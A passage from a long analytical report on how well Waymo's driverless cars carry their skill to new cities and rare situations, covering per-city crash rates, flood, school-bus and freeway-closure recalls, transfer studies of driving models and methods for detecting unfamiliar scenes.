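| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 77 percent lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.32 | 1.93 | 84 percent lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 77 percent lower |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.24 | 2.32 | 90 percent lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.23 | 2.77 | 92 percent lower |

Waymo's rate hardly varies between the cities, although the human rate in Atlanta is twice that in Phoenix. Its cars did at least as well in the newer cities as in those where Waymo had driven for years.

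The last two rows are based on only about five crashes in Austin, where the benchmark predicts 49, and two in Atlanta, where it predicts 24. But the gap is too wide to be luck. The 95 percent interval for Atlanta's underlying number of crashes extends only to about seven, which would still be 70 percent below the benchmark. For Austin, this is much better evidence than the two crashes available to IIHS up to 2024.

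These figures show that skill in ordinary traffic carried over to two more cities after preparation. They combine the first weeks in each city with all later driving, so they cannot show whether the cars drove worse at first and then improved. They also leave out freeways and every city that opened after Atlanta, including all those with snow. Like the overall crash rate, they show little about rare conditions.

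### A flood that the car had detected

Waymo has presented rain as a case where skill learned in one place carried over to others, writing that testing in Miami was instrumental in bringing driverless service in wet weather to California and Phoenix. Waymo reports that its fleet was available 99.4 percent of the time during a winter of record rain in California. Later software allowed the cars to drive in a wider range of fog.

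Floods were a separate problem. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car and kept going, according to Waymo's recall report. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

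Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to its report, the cars tended to slow but not stop on faster roads when a lane might be impassable. The interim remedy, which reached every car on the day of the incident, used weather-related limits and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. It did not improve how they judged water. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement that the permanent remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

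The interim limits did not end the problem. In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that a car in Atlanta had again driven into a flooded street after the recall. On November 18, cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended service there for a day. Five days later, it stopped its Bay Area service ahead of more forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

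The San Antonio incident resembles Koopman's example of the flooded road, except that the car did recognise the water. It lacked a suitable response. Shallow and deep water can look alike from above, so a driver has to judge the depth from other clues, such as a kerb that has disappeared or other cars turning back.

The San Antonio incident exposed a weakness in one kind of weather rather than a failure to adapt to a new city, although the cars had been driverless there for only a few months. The recall covered the whole fleet, including cars in cities that Waymo had served for years, and the November trouble happened in San Francisco, where driverless operation began in 2022. Expansion into places with violent rainstorms gave the weakness more chances to appear. Waymo's skill seems to depend more on conditions than on location, because a regular route under two feet of water can differ more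 from the software's earlier driving than a dry street in a new city does.

Other mistakes in new cities are harder to attribute to the change of city. KUNC reported that a Waymo in Denver drove past barricades into a farmers market, injuring no one. Older Waymo cities also have barricades and street markets, so the car might have done the same there.

### Snow, left-hand traffic and foreign cities

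Snow is the main weather condition still missing from Waymo's driverless record. It hides lane markings, narrows streets and reduces grip, and each requires a different adjustment. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and lowers speed and braking force when the tyres lose traction. Heated and self-cleaning sensors are meant to keep working in snowfall. By October 2025 the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and had also tested on closed courses and in simulation.

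Those miles are useful for training but too few to establish a crash rate. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets, so an average driver would probably have none in 50,000 miles. The rate must be higher in snow, but not by enough to make 50,000 miles conclusive.

Waymo tested in six snowy places during the winter of 2025–26. In Philadelphia it drove with a person at the wheel, according to Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*. Some of the remaining problems concern the service more than the driving, such as where to let a passenger out when a snowbank lines the kerb. The Denver service opened in September 2026, and in late November Waymo was still testing its cars in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company has said it will set guidelines for winter operation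 based on local conditions. If it stops the service whenever snow falls, a safe winter in Denver will be little evidence of how well its cars drive in snow.

Waymo's deployment in left-hand traffic is at an earlier stage. The company has been testing in London without passengers, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026). In Tokyo, it began collecting data with human drivers in 2025 and aims to open a driverless service in 2027, starting with a small fleet and expanding to about 100 cars, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo, Japanese partners target driverless taxi service in Tokyo in 2027*. Waymo has also announced Singapore as a future market.

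Both the law and the technology are holding these launches back. Japan still requires a person in the driver's seat however capable the car is, according to The Business Times' *Waymo to start Tokyo robotaxi service next year in Asia push* (2026), and analysts do not expect wider approval in Britain before 2027 or 2028. The absence of driverless Waymos in these cities therefore does not show that the cars could not drive there. It does mean that all of Waymo's driverless miles so far come from one country, where everyone drives on the right.

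### What happens without local preparation

Researchers can test a model in a city it has not been prepared for, which a company would not risk on a public street. They train it on recordings from one place and test it on recordings from another.

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars in lidar data, using recordings made around Karlsruhe on clear days. They tested it on Waymo recordings from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than 70 percent of the total volume covered by the two. On the easiest cases, nearby cars in plain view, the German-trained detector scored 11.9 out of 100, while a detector trained on Waymo's own data scored 85.3.

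The score dropped mostly because the detector got the size of American cars wrong. Germany's best-selling car was a Volkswagen Golf about four metres long, and America's was a Ford pickup about five metres long. Lidar reaches only the near side of a car, so the network has to estimate the far side from the cars in its training data. Under the 70 percent rule, even small errors in size can turn a detection into a miss. A box that is 12 percent too small in length, width and height covers only 0.88³, or 68 percent, of the true volume, so it fails. When the researchers gave the detected cars their true sizes and changed nothing else, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

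The researchers also tried a fix that needs no labelled American scenes. They enlarged the cars in the German recordings by the average size difference between the two sets of cars, then trained the detector a little further on the altered scenes. This raised the score to 53.3. Training on ten labelled American scenes instead raised it to 70.9. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the lidar sensors, which also differed. A large failure in a new place can therefore have a narrow cause and a simple fix, although this fix still required knowing the average size of cars there.

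Newer studies test end-to-end models rather than a detector alone. Many use nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore, two cities that drive on opposite sides of the road. The usual measures are the average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took over the next three seconds, and the share of planned paths that would have hit something. *RoCA* (2025) gives results for two models, SparseDrive and VAD, before and after further training on recordings from the new city:

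| Model | Trained in | Tested in | Path error and collisions, unprepared | After training on local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Boston | Singapore | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 0.544 m, 0.114% |
| SparseDrive | Singapore | Boston | 1.014 m, 0.241% | 0.671 m, 0.122% |
| VAD | Boston | Singapore | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 1.193 m, 0.263% |
| VAD | Singapore | Boston | 1.157 m, 0.224% | 1.105 m, 0.190% |

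Local data cut SparseDrive's path error by 34 to 40 percent but VAD's by only about 4 percent, so how much a model suffers without local data depends a good deal on the model. The training method also matters. *RoCA* proposes one that ties each scene to a library of typical manoeuvres, and without any data from Singapore it halved VAD's collision rate there, from 0.430 to 0.211 percent.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a larger gap. A SparseDrive model trained only in Boston had a path error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01 percent to between 0.10 and 0.51 percent. Harder streets may explain part of the increase, since the test had no Singapore-trained model for comparison and the collision rate varied fivefold across the three districts.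 When the researchers let the model adjust itself to the new scenes during the test, it recovered between 10 and 36 percent of the lost path accuracy.

Synthetic images can make up for some of the missing local experience. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston, where it scored 10.2 out of 100. Pretraining it on synthetic scenes in the style of Boston raised the score to 13.1. When they described the style with captions from Singapore instead, the score was only 11.2, so most of the gain depended on having pictures of Boston.

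All these models trained on very little data by commercial standards, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about Waymo's cars. The tests of planned paths are also open-loop, meaning the model's path never controls the car, so a small steering error cannot grow into a large one.

### A planner that drives on the wrong side

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests, in which errors do accumulate. The tests excluded perception, so the planner received the positions of nearby vehicles and the road layout as data. It had nine seconds to reach a goal in a simulator. A planner trained to imitate human drivers in Boston reached the goal in 42 percent of 800 test scenarios in Singapore. It left the road in 36 percent, and in most of the other failures it ran out of time.

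The move to Singapore explains only part of that result. A planner trained by the same method on 3,200 scenarios from Singapore itself reached the goal only 55 percent of the time, so more than three-quarters of the Boston planner's failures would have remained if it had trained locally. The imitation method was weak in both cities, and the change of city made it somewhat weaker.

The researchers then let copies of the Boston planner practise against each other on a map of Singapore, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. The planner earned points for reaching its goal and lost them for collisions and for leaving the road. It was also penalised for straying too far from its original, human-like style. After a billion steps of practice, it succeeded in 87 to 94 percent of scenarios and left the road in fewer than 1 percent. The same kind of practice on Boston's streets helped much less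 in Singapore.

Some of the original errors arose because the two cities drive on different sides of the road. In one scenario, a planner trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston, drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. But training in one country doesn't always produce this habit. *TerraZero* (2026) tested a planner that had learned entirely by practising against itself on maps of several American cities. Its training included no left-hand traffic, yet its driving in Singapore scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a planner whose training had included Singapore. It had apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes rather than to keep right.

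The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. One possible explanation is that a planner that imitates drivers in a single city learns their habits along with the principle behind them, while one that practises on varied maps without human examples can find the principle more easily. Whatever the reason, left-hand traffic seems manageable for a planner with a reliable map. Wang and colleagues warn that a map does not capture local driving culture, and that their results do not show that a planner is ready for real streets.

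### Driving with less of a map

Wayve, a British company, and Tesla rely much less on detailed maps than Waymo does. Their approach could remove a slow step from entering a new city, and it avoids some map errors. A mislabelled lane edge contributed to the dragging in the Cruise crash, and a missing road edge contributed to a Waymo car hitting a pole in Phoenix. But a car without a detailed map has to work out the lanes, priorities and local rules from what it can see. If a parked van hides a stop sign, the car has no record that the sign is there. This approach depends more heavily on generalisation because local knowledge has to come from the learned model.

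Wayve test-drove its system in 500 cities in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the company found that a large model can work without local data in cities similar enough to its training data, but needs local recordings in places with distinctly different traffic patterns. This account is plausible and agrees with the experiments, but it is the company's description of its own supervised tests.

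The London service that Wayve and Uber started in September 2026 had 15 cars, each with a safety driver. During a press ride past Westminster Abbey, through pedestrian crossings and construction zones, the driver's hands stayed on his lap, according to The Irish Times. London is demanding to drive in because, as Chan points out in *Robotaxi service debuts on London’s busy streets*, its streets are narrow and pedestrians may legally cross wherever they like. But an uneventful ride cannot establish a crash rate, and the service adds no driverless miles while a safety driver is ready to take over.

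Tesla's robotaxis use cameras without lidar or radar. Both Tesla and Waymo are bringing their cars to Detroit, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), so the two approaches may soon drive in the same snow. Comparing them there would be more informative than comparing them in different cities, if both companies drove without supervision and published their mileage. Even then, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the map, because the companies also differ in their sensors, their training data and the conditions in which they choose to operate.

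Of the three companies, only Waymo has so far published enough driverless mileage to calculate a crash rate for each city. David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, has said he hopes other developers will publish similar data. Waymo's record supports the claim that a car with a detailed map can carry its skill to a new city after preparation. It does not show that the map is necessary, and the lack of comparable figures for Wayve and Tesla is not evidence that their approach fails.

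The Chinese operators Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai run robotaxis in several cities at home and have been expanding into Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, according to Chan. Pony.ai's technology is also in use in Zagreb, where the cars still have safety drivers, and Baidu has been testing in London. This spread suggests that companies other than Waymo can also move their systems to new places with preparation. It doesn't show how safely the cars drive in each place. That would require crash counts and mileage, and NHTSA's crash reporting order does not apply to fleets outside the United States.

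## Does fixing each failure shorten the tail?

When a driverless car makes a mistake, its operator can correct the software in every car it runs. If each correction also prevents mistakes in related situations, the long tail gets shorter with experience. But if each correction covers only one situation, Koopman's heavy-tail calculation implies that a company could fix failures for years and leave its cars almost as exposed as before. Two of Waymo's failures, driving past stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes, make a good test because both recurred after the company had fixed them.

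### From one mistake to a new release

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, according to its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

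In October, Waymo's engineers found a cause for a rise in the rate of such events. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, had changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Because of the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to make room.

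To fix a failure, engineers usually need more examples than road driving has produced. They can search the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, stage new ones or build them in simulation. They then change the software and test it on those scenes and on ordinary driving. In the school bus case, a Waymo safety committee decided on October 30 not to wait for the next scheduled release. The company sent out the corrected software in stages from November 5, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known event.

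When a company corrects a mistake made by one driverless car, every other car in the fleet gets the same correction, as do cars the company has yet to build, so the mistake can in principle be the last of its kind. Even if the repair takes several months, that is fast compared with how human drivers learn. Someone who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may learn from it, but other drivers don't, and every year new drivers start from nothing.

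A correction can still go wrong. It may be too narrow and work only for scenes very like the original. The new examples may not change the car's behaviour enough. Or the correction may damage something that used to work, as any update can. The school bus fault began this way. The feature for making room had existed before August without causing the fault, which started when Waymo changed the prediction software. Testing before a release should catch such side effects, but engineers can test only the situations they think to include.

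### School buses after the fix

Waymo announced in early December 2025 that it would recall the software. Every affected car already had the fix by then, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company said it believed its fixes were enough to improve safety and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

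The request came out of a dispute in Austin, where the school district has cameras on its buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

The Austin district also tried to help. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). In December the company tested its software on the district's buses, according to a photo caption in Ekbatani (2026), *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo could hardly have had more relevant material on a known weakness, since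 its cars had been passing these same buses.

The violations continued, and Ekbatani reported that the district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026, with the latest only days earlier. Koopman says that retraining on an edge case can fail, citing a March 2026 Wired article whose headline says the district's attempt to help train the cars didn't work.

In early December, about 14 school weeks into the year, news reports put the number of violations in Austin at 19. The next five came in about four school weeks. The rate was roughly the same in both periods, at a little over one a week. Five violations are too few to rule out a real improvement, but there is no sign of a large one.

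One of the January violations had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. On January 12, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car approached an oncoming school bus on a five-lane street and was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

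This would have happened even if the November fix had worked perfectly. The fix stopped the software from moving the car to make room for a bus when it should have stayed stopped, but here the car went because a person had given it wrong information. The Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation was different again. That car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). A parent would see the same failure in all three cases, though they may be separate engineering problems. In the terms of Koopman's calculation, "school bus" covers several different surprises, and fixing one did not fix the others.

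In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents in it happened after Waymo had finished the update, so the cars went on passing school buses. The rate of incidents could still have fallen a long way, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, whereas almost a year had passed since the fix, with more cars on the road.

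The Straits Times reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence of progress, since the Austin district alone had counted 24 violations in five months. But a citation depends on a camera or a police officer, and the first event Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one. Schools were also closed for much of the summer.

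### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Within a year, the company had completed the repair cycle twice for the same kind of mistake and started a third.

| 2026 | Closed-lane incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 cars, Phoenix | Temporary limits on freeway driving and better information about closures |
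| May 18 | 7 cars, San Francisco Bay Area | A pause in freeway service, a recall of 3,871 cars and new software by June 29 |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 incidents | – |
| November 9 | 3 incidents | A ban in California, a national pause and a recall of 4,488 cars, with no final fix yet |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. A month later, cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones from the adjacent lane. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. Better information about planned closures does little to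 correct the second fault, so the April measures were probably too narrow.

Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told the New York Times that the car drove like a "frightened animal". The Star reported that it swerved through the cones, sped up to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers while police shouted at it to stop.

Waymo's June remedy was broad. The company improved the car's recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down whenever it detects that it may be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones and made more remote assistance available there. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and passengers could take freeway routes again in late July.

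Waymo's cars were in closed lanes again by October. On November 5, three of them entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other cities too.

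Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that none of the October and November incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. This prevents all such incidents, as the weather limits were meant to do for flooded roads, but it shrinks the operational design domain and leaves the software no better at recognising a closed lane.

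The similar counts before and after the June update, 13 cars in April and May and 11 incidents in October and November, don't show that the update achieved almost nothing. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period, and its fleet and service area both grew in between. The incidents also came in bursts, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, several cars may have misjudged the same scene, so seven cars may represent only one or two situations.

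### The officer behind the traffic

On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another that also covered all 4,488 cars. It followed a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to a summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

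The Waymo car interpreted the officer's gesture correctly, which one might have expected to be the hard part, but it stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software made a comparable mistake in Tempe in 2018, when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo's system is different and much newer, and there is no reason to think the two mistakes share a cause. But a fix at one company does not repair another company's cars, and Waymo had to learn its own version of the lesson about retaining past information.

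Waymo finished this update on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It took six months from the collision, compared with eight weeks for the school bus problem, and is too recent for anyone outside the company to judge.

### Why a fix might not hold

Koopman suspects that some repairs fail because of end-to-end learning, though he labels this as speculation. End-to-end learning makes it easier to get sophisticated behaviour with less engineering at the start. But when a model trained this way learns an unwanted behaviour, engineers may struggle to work out which training data would remove it.

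In a program written by hand, an engineer can look for the rule that made the car pull away and change it. In a large network, that behaviour is spread over many parameters, which also produce everything else the car does. The engineer can add examples and retrain the network, but can't be sure that this will correct the fault or preserve the car's good behaviour.

The conjecture only partly explains Waymo's recalls. Waymo's software has separate stages, so it is not fully end-to-end. Waymo says the school bus fault arose because new predictions interacted badly with an existing feature, a kind of problem engineers knew about long before neural networks. The wrong answer on January 12 came from a person. The closed freeway lanes are a better candidate, since the cars made the same sort of mistake after a broad fix, but Waymo has not said publicly what went wrong the second time. If Koopman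 is right, companies whose systems are closer to end-to-end, such as Wayve and Tesla, should have more trouble than Waymo removing known faults, but nobody outside those companies has the data to check.

Waymo's public replies describe results but do not explain the mechanism behind them. According to The Star, Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told the New York Times in August 2026 that the recent recalls were proactive, that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded, and that "the ones that do occur inform ongoing improvements". Franklin Trujillo, who leads the expansion, said the goal was to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before".

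### More incidents at a lower rate

Karp's claim may seem hard to square with the news, but a falling rate and a growing number of incidents can go together. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and makes one serious mistake every 100,000 miles, which comes to 100 mistakes a month. The engineers then halve the rate, to one mistake every 200,000 miles, while the mileage grows fivefold to 50 million. The fleet now makes 250 mistakes a month:

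½ × 5 = 2.5 times as many.

To keep the number of failures at 100, the engineers would have had to cut the failure rate to a fifth of what it was. The growth in this example is realistic, as Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026. The rate matters most to passengers because it determines the risk of a single trip, but a fire department or a road crew has to deal with the total number of failures.

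Recalls give only a very crude check, because one recall can cover any number of incidents and the company has some say in when to file. The Star counts three recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, and three in the 22 months before that. Recalls were therefore two to three times as frequent in the later period, which is roughly what we would expect if the rate halved while the fleet grew fivefold.

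Waymo publishes its crashes and miles, but not a count or definition of edge cases, so outsiders cannot check whether their rate is falling. The definition matters because, if Waymo counts only events that led to a complaint, the rate may fall as people get used to the cars. The rate per mile can also fall without any improvement in the software if most of the added miles are on easier streets.

A better measure would count, for each kind of situation, how often the cars met it and how often they got it wrong, month by month and for each software version. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for part of this, namely the number of times that each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Such figures would settle some questions quickly. Suppose that before a fix the cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000. If the fix did nothing, the chance of getting through the next 3,000 encounters without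 a mistake would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05,

so 3,000 clean encounters would be good evidence that the fix had helped. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped bus a week, the fleet would have that evidence in a week. Showing that the rate had dropped below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean encounters, or ten weeks. The encounters would have to be varied, though, because thousands of stops for the same few buses on the same streets would reveal little about the rest of the family.

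Those counts would show whether a particular repair had worked. Whether the tail is getting shorter depends on how often per mile the cars fail in ways engineers have never recorded before. That rate should fall steadily if repairs carry over to related situations, even as the cars enter new cities. Otherwise it may hardly move, even if every repair holds. Koopman thinks companies will never catch all the edge cases, and the question is whether they can catch enough for people to accept the remaining risk. He puts that point "easily a decade away", if they can reach it at all.

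## Can a car tell that a situation is unfamiliar, and who helps it then?

A driverless car does not have to handle every rare situation alone if it can detect one in time and get help. Koopman describes today's robotaxi services as a hybrid in which a computer does most of the driving and people supply common sense when it meets an edge case. He thinks the services could not run without those people, except in very limited conditions. But the car will request help only if it detects that it is in difficulty, and Koopman told the New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation", according to The Star.

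### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Suppose that a network gives every object one of three labels: vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. It calculates a score z for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3)).

A loose horse then trots down the street. The training data contained no horses, and the network has no label for one.

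| Object | Vehicle score | Cyclist score | Pedestrian score | Probability of "cyclist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cyclist | 8 | 12 | 7 | 97.6 percent |
| Horse | 2 | 6 | 1 | 97.6 percent |
| Something stranger still | 4 | 12 | 2 | 99.96 percent |

The horse fits every label worse than the cyclist does, so all its scores are lower. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same in both rows, so both get the same probabilities. The three probabilities also have to add up to 100 percent, so "none of these" gets no probability.

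The last row shows why a network can become more confident as an input becomes less familiar. In many common networks, if an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, the label scores eventually grow in proportion to the distance. The gaps between the scores grow too, so the highest probability approaches 100 percent. Training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the network only for telling the three labels apart on examples that belong to one of them.

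### How software can detect the unfamiliar

The simplest detector flags any object whose highest probability is below a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 90 percent, it accepts the horse as a cyclist. At 98 percent, it flags the horse but also the ordinary cyclist, and it still misses the stranger object.

Another method ignores the probabilities and measures how far the object is from the training examples. Inside the network, each object becomes a list of numbers called features, f(x). Engineers calculate the average features μ_k of each label and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest label is

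D(x) = min over k of √[(f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)].

If the features vary independently, this amounts to counting standard deviations. Suppose cyclists average 10 on both feature A and feature B, with a standard deviation of 2 on A and 0.5 on B. An object that scores 12 on both is one standard deviation from the average on A and four on B, so its distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. Few cyclists would be that far from the average. The method fails if, after training, the network's features leave out whatever distinguishes a horse from a cyclist, because a horse then has similar features to a cyclist.

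Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. For M networks that give a label the probabilities p_1 to p_M, with average p̄, the disagreement is

V = (1/M) × [(p_1 − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²].

If five networks put the probability of a cyclist at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6, the average is 0.5 and the variance V is 0.092, a standard deviation of about 0.3. For an ordinary cyclist, V would be close to zero. But V can also be low when the networks are wrong, because networks trained on the same recordings can all lack the same examples and give the same wrong answer. Running five networks also takes much more computing power than running one.

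A car can also detect an obstacle without identifying it. If lidar pulses return from something solid above the road surface, the car has a reason not to drive there. This would detect the horse, but it would not predict where the horse will go next. Uber's software in Tempe treated objects it could not identify as stationary. The car also needs a way to ignore steam and other harmless things, and Waymo's software seems to have made a mistake at this step with the utility pole in Phoenix.

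Basic detection methods raise many false alarms on real street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark from 2021, contains photographs of roads with animals, odd vehicles and other things that standard driving data lack. When researchers set each detector to catch 95 percent of the pixels in these objects, a confidence threshold also flagged about 72 percent of the ordinary pixels. The figure was about 87 percent for Mahalanobis distance and 91 percent for an ensemble of networks. A detector trained on unrelated pictures of unfamiliar objects reduced it to 15 percent, and by 2023 the best detectors had reached about 5 percent. This is real progress, but the photographs were chosen because they contain a visibly strange object.

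Even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that 0.03 percent of miles contain something unfamiliar, the share that reviewers kept as challenging in Waymo's WOD-E2E study. Suppose the detector judges each mile once, catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar miles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In early 2026 Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week. Over that distance the detector would catch 1,140 unfamiliar miles, miss 60 and raise about 40,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar miles.

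### Familiar things in a new combination

All these methods work best on strange objects. A new combination of familiar things is harder to flag because each part looks normal. Koopman asks how a car would interpret a student at a street corner with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. The detectors for people and for signs could both be correct and highly confident, but the car would still have to work out how the person and the sign relate. A crossing guard's stop paddle likewise means "stay stopped" when the guard holds it out, but nothing when it hangs upside down by the guard's side.

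Two things can each be common but very rarely appear together, so a detector would have to judge the whole scene. But a measure of how much one street scene differs from others mostly reflects large features such as buildings, road and sky, and a sign on a shirt hardly changes it.

Flagging every pair of objects that don't appear together in the training data would not work either, because most new pairs, such as a stop sign and an ice cream van, are harmless. A useful detector would have to identify which combinations change how a car should drive, and that takes much of the same understanding that the driving software lacked. Models that reason about a scene may do better, but they have to draw on knowledge from outside the driving data.

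### From a warning to a stop

The mildest response to a warning is to slow down, which gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less severe. The uncertainty often clears within seconds, for example when a van moves and reveals what was behind it. If it doesn't, the car can request help from a remote assistant or enter a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping.

Stopping lowers the risk of a crash but can create other dangers. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that stops because it cannot proceed safely may block an ambulance, and that the industry's safety standards were not mainly written to cover this kind of harm. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. None of these cases definitely led to an injury.

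Where a car stops therefore matters. Aurora says its driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request got no answer (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waiting for an answer in a traffic lane is different. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that if a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at Level 3 of the SAE scale rather than Level 4. He has pressed for four years for the scale to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

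Smith's point about the stop is stronger than his point about the automation level. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over the driving, and Waymo's remote assistants cannot do that. But a car that cannot leave an intersection until someone answers depends on a person, whatever its level.

### What the helpers can do, and how often they do it

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and his office published the replies. Waymo wrote that its agents answer individual requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. They usually answer within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for another request. Some requests are only about whether the car is empty or clean. In others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car's software can delay or reject the suggestion, for example because a cyclist is approaching.

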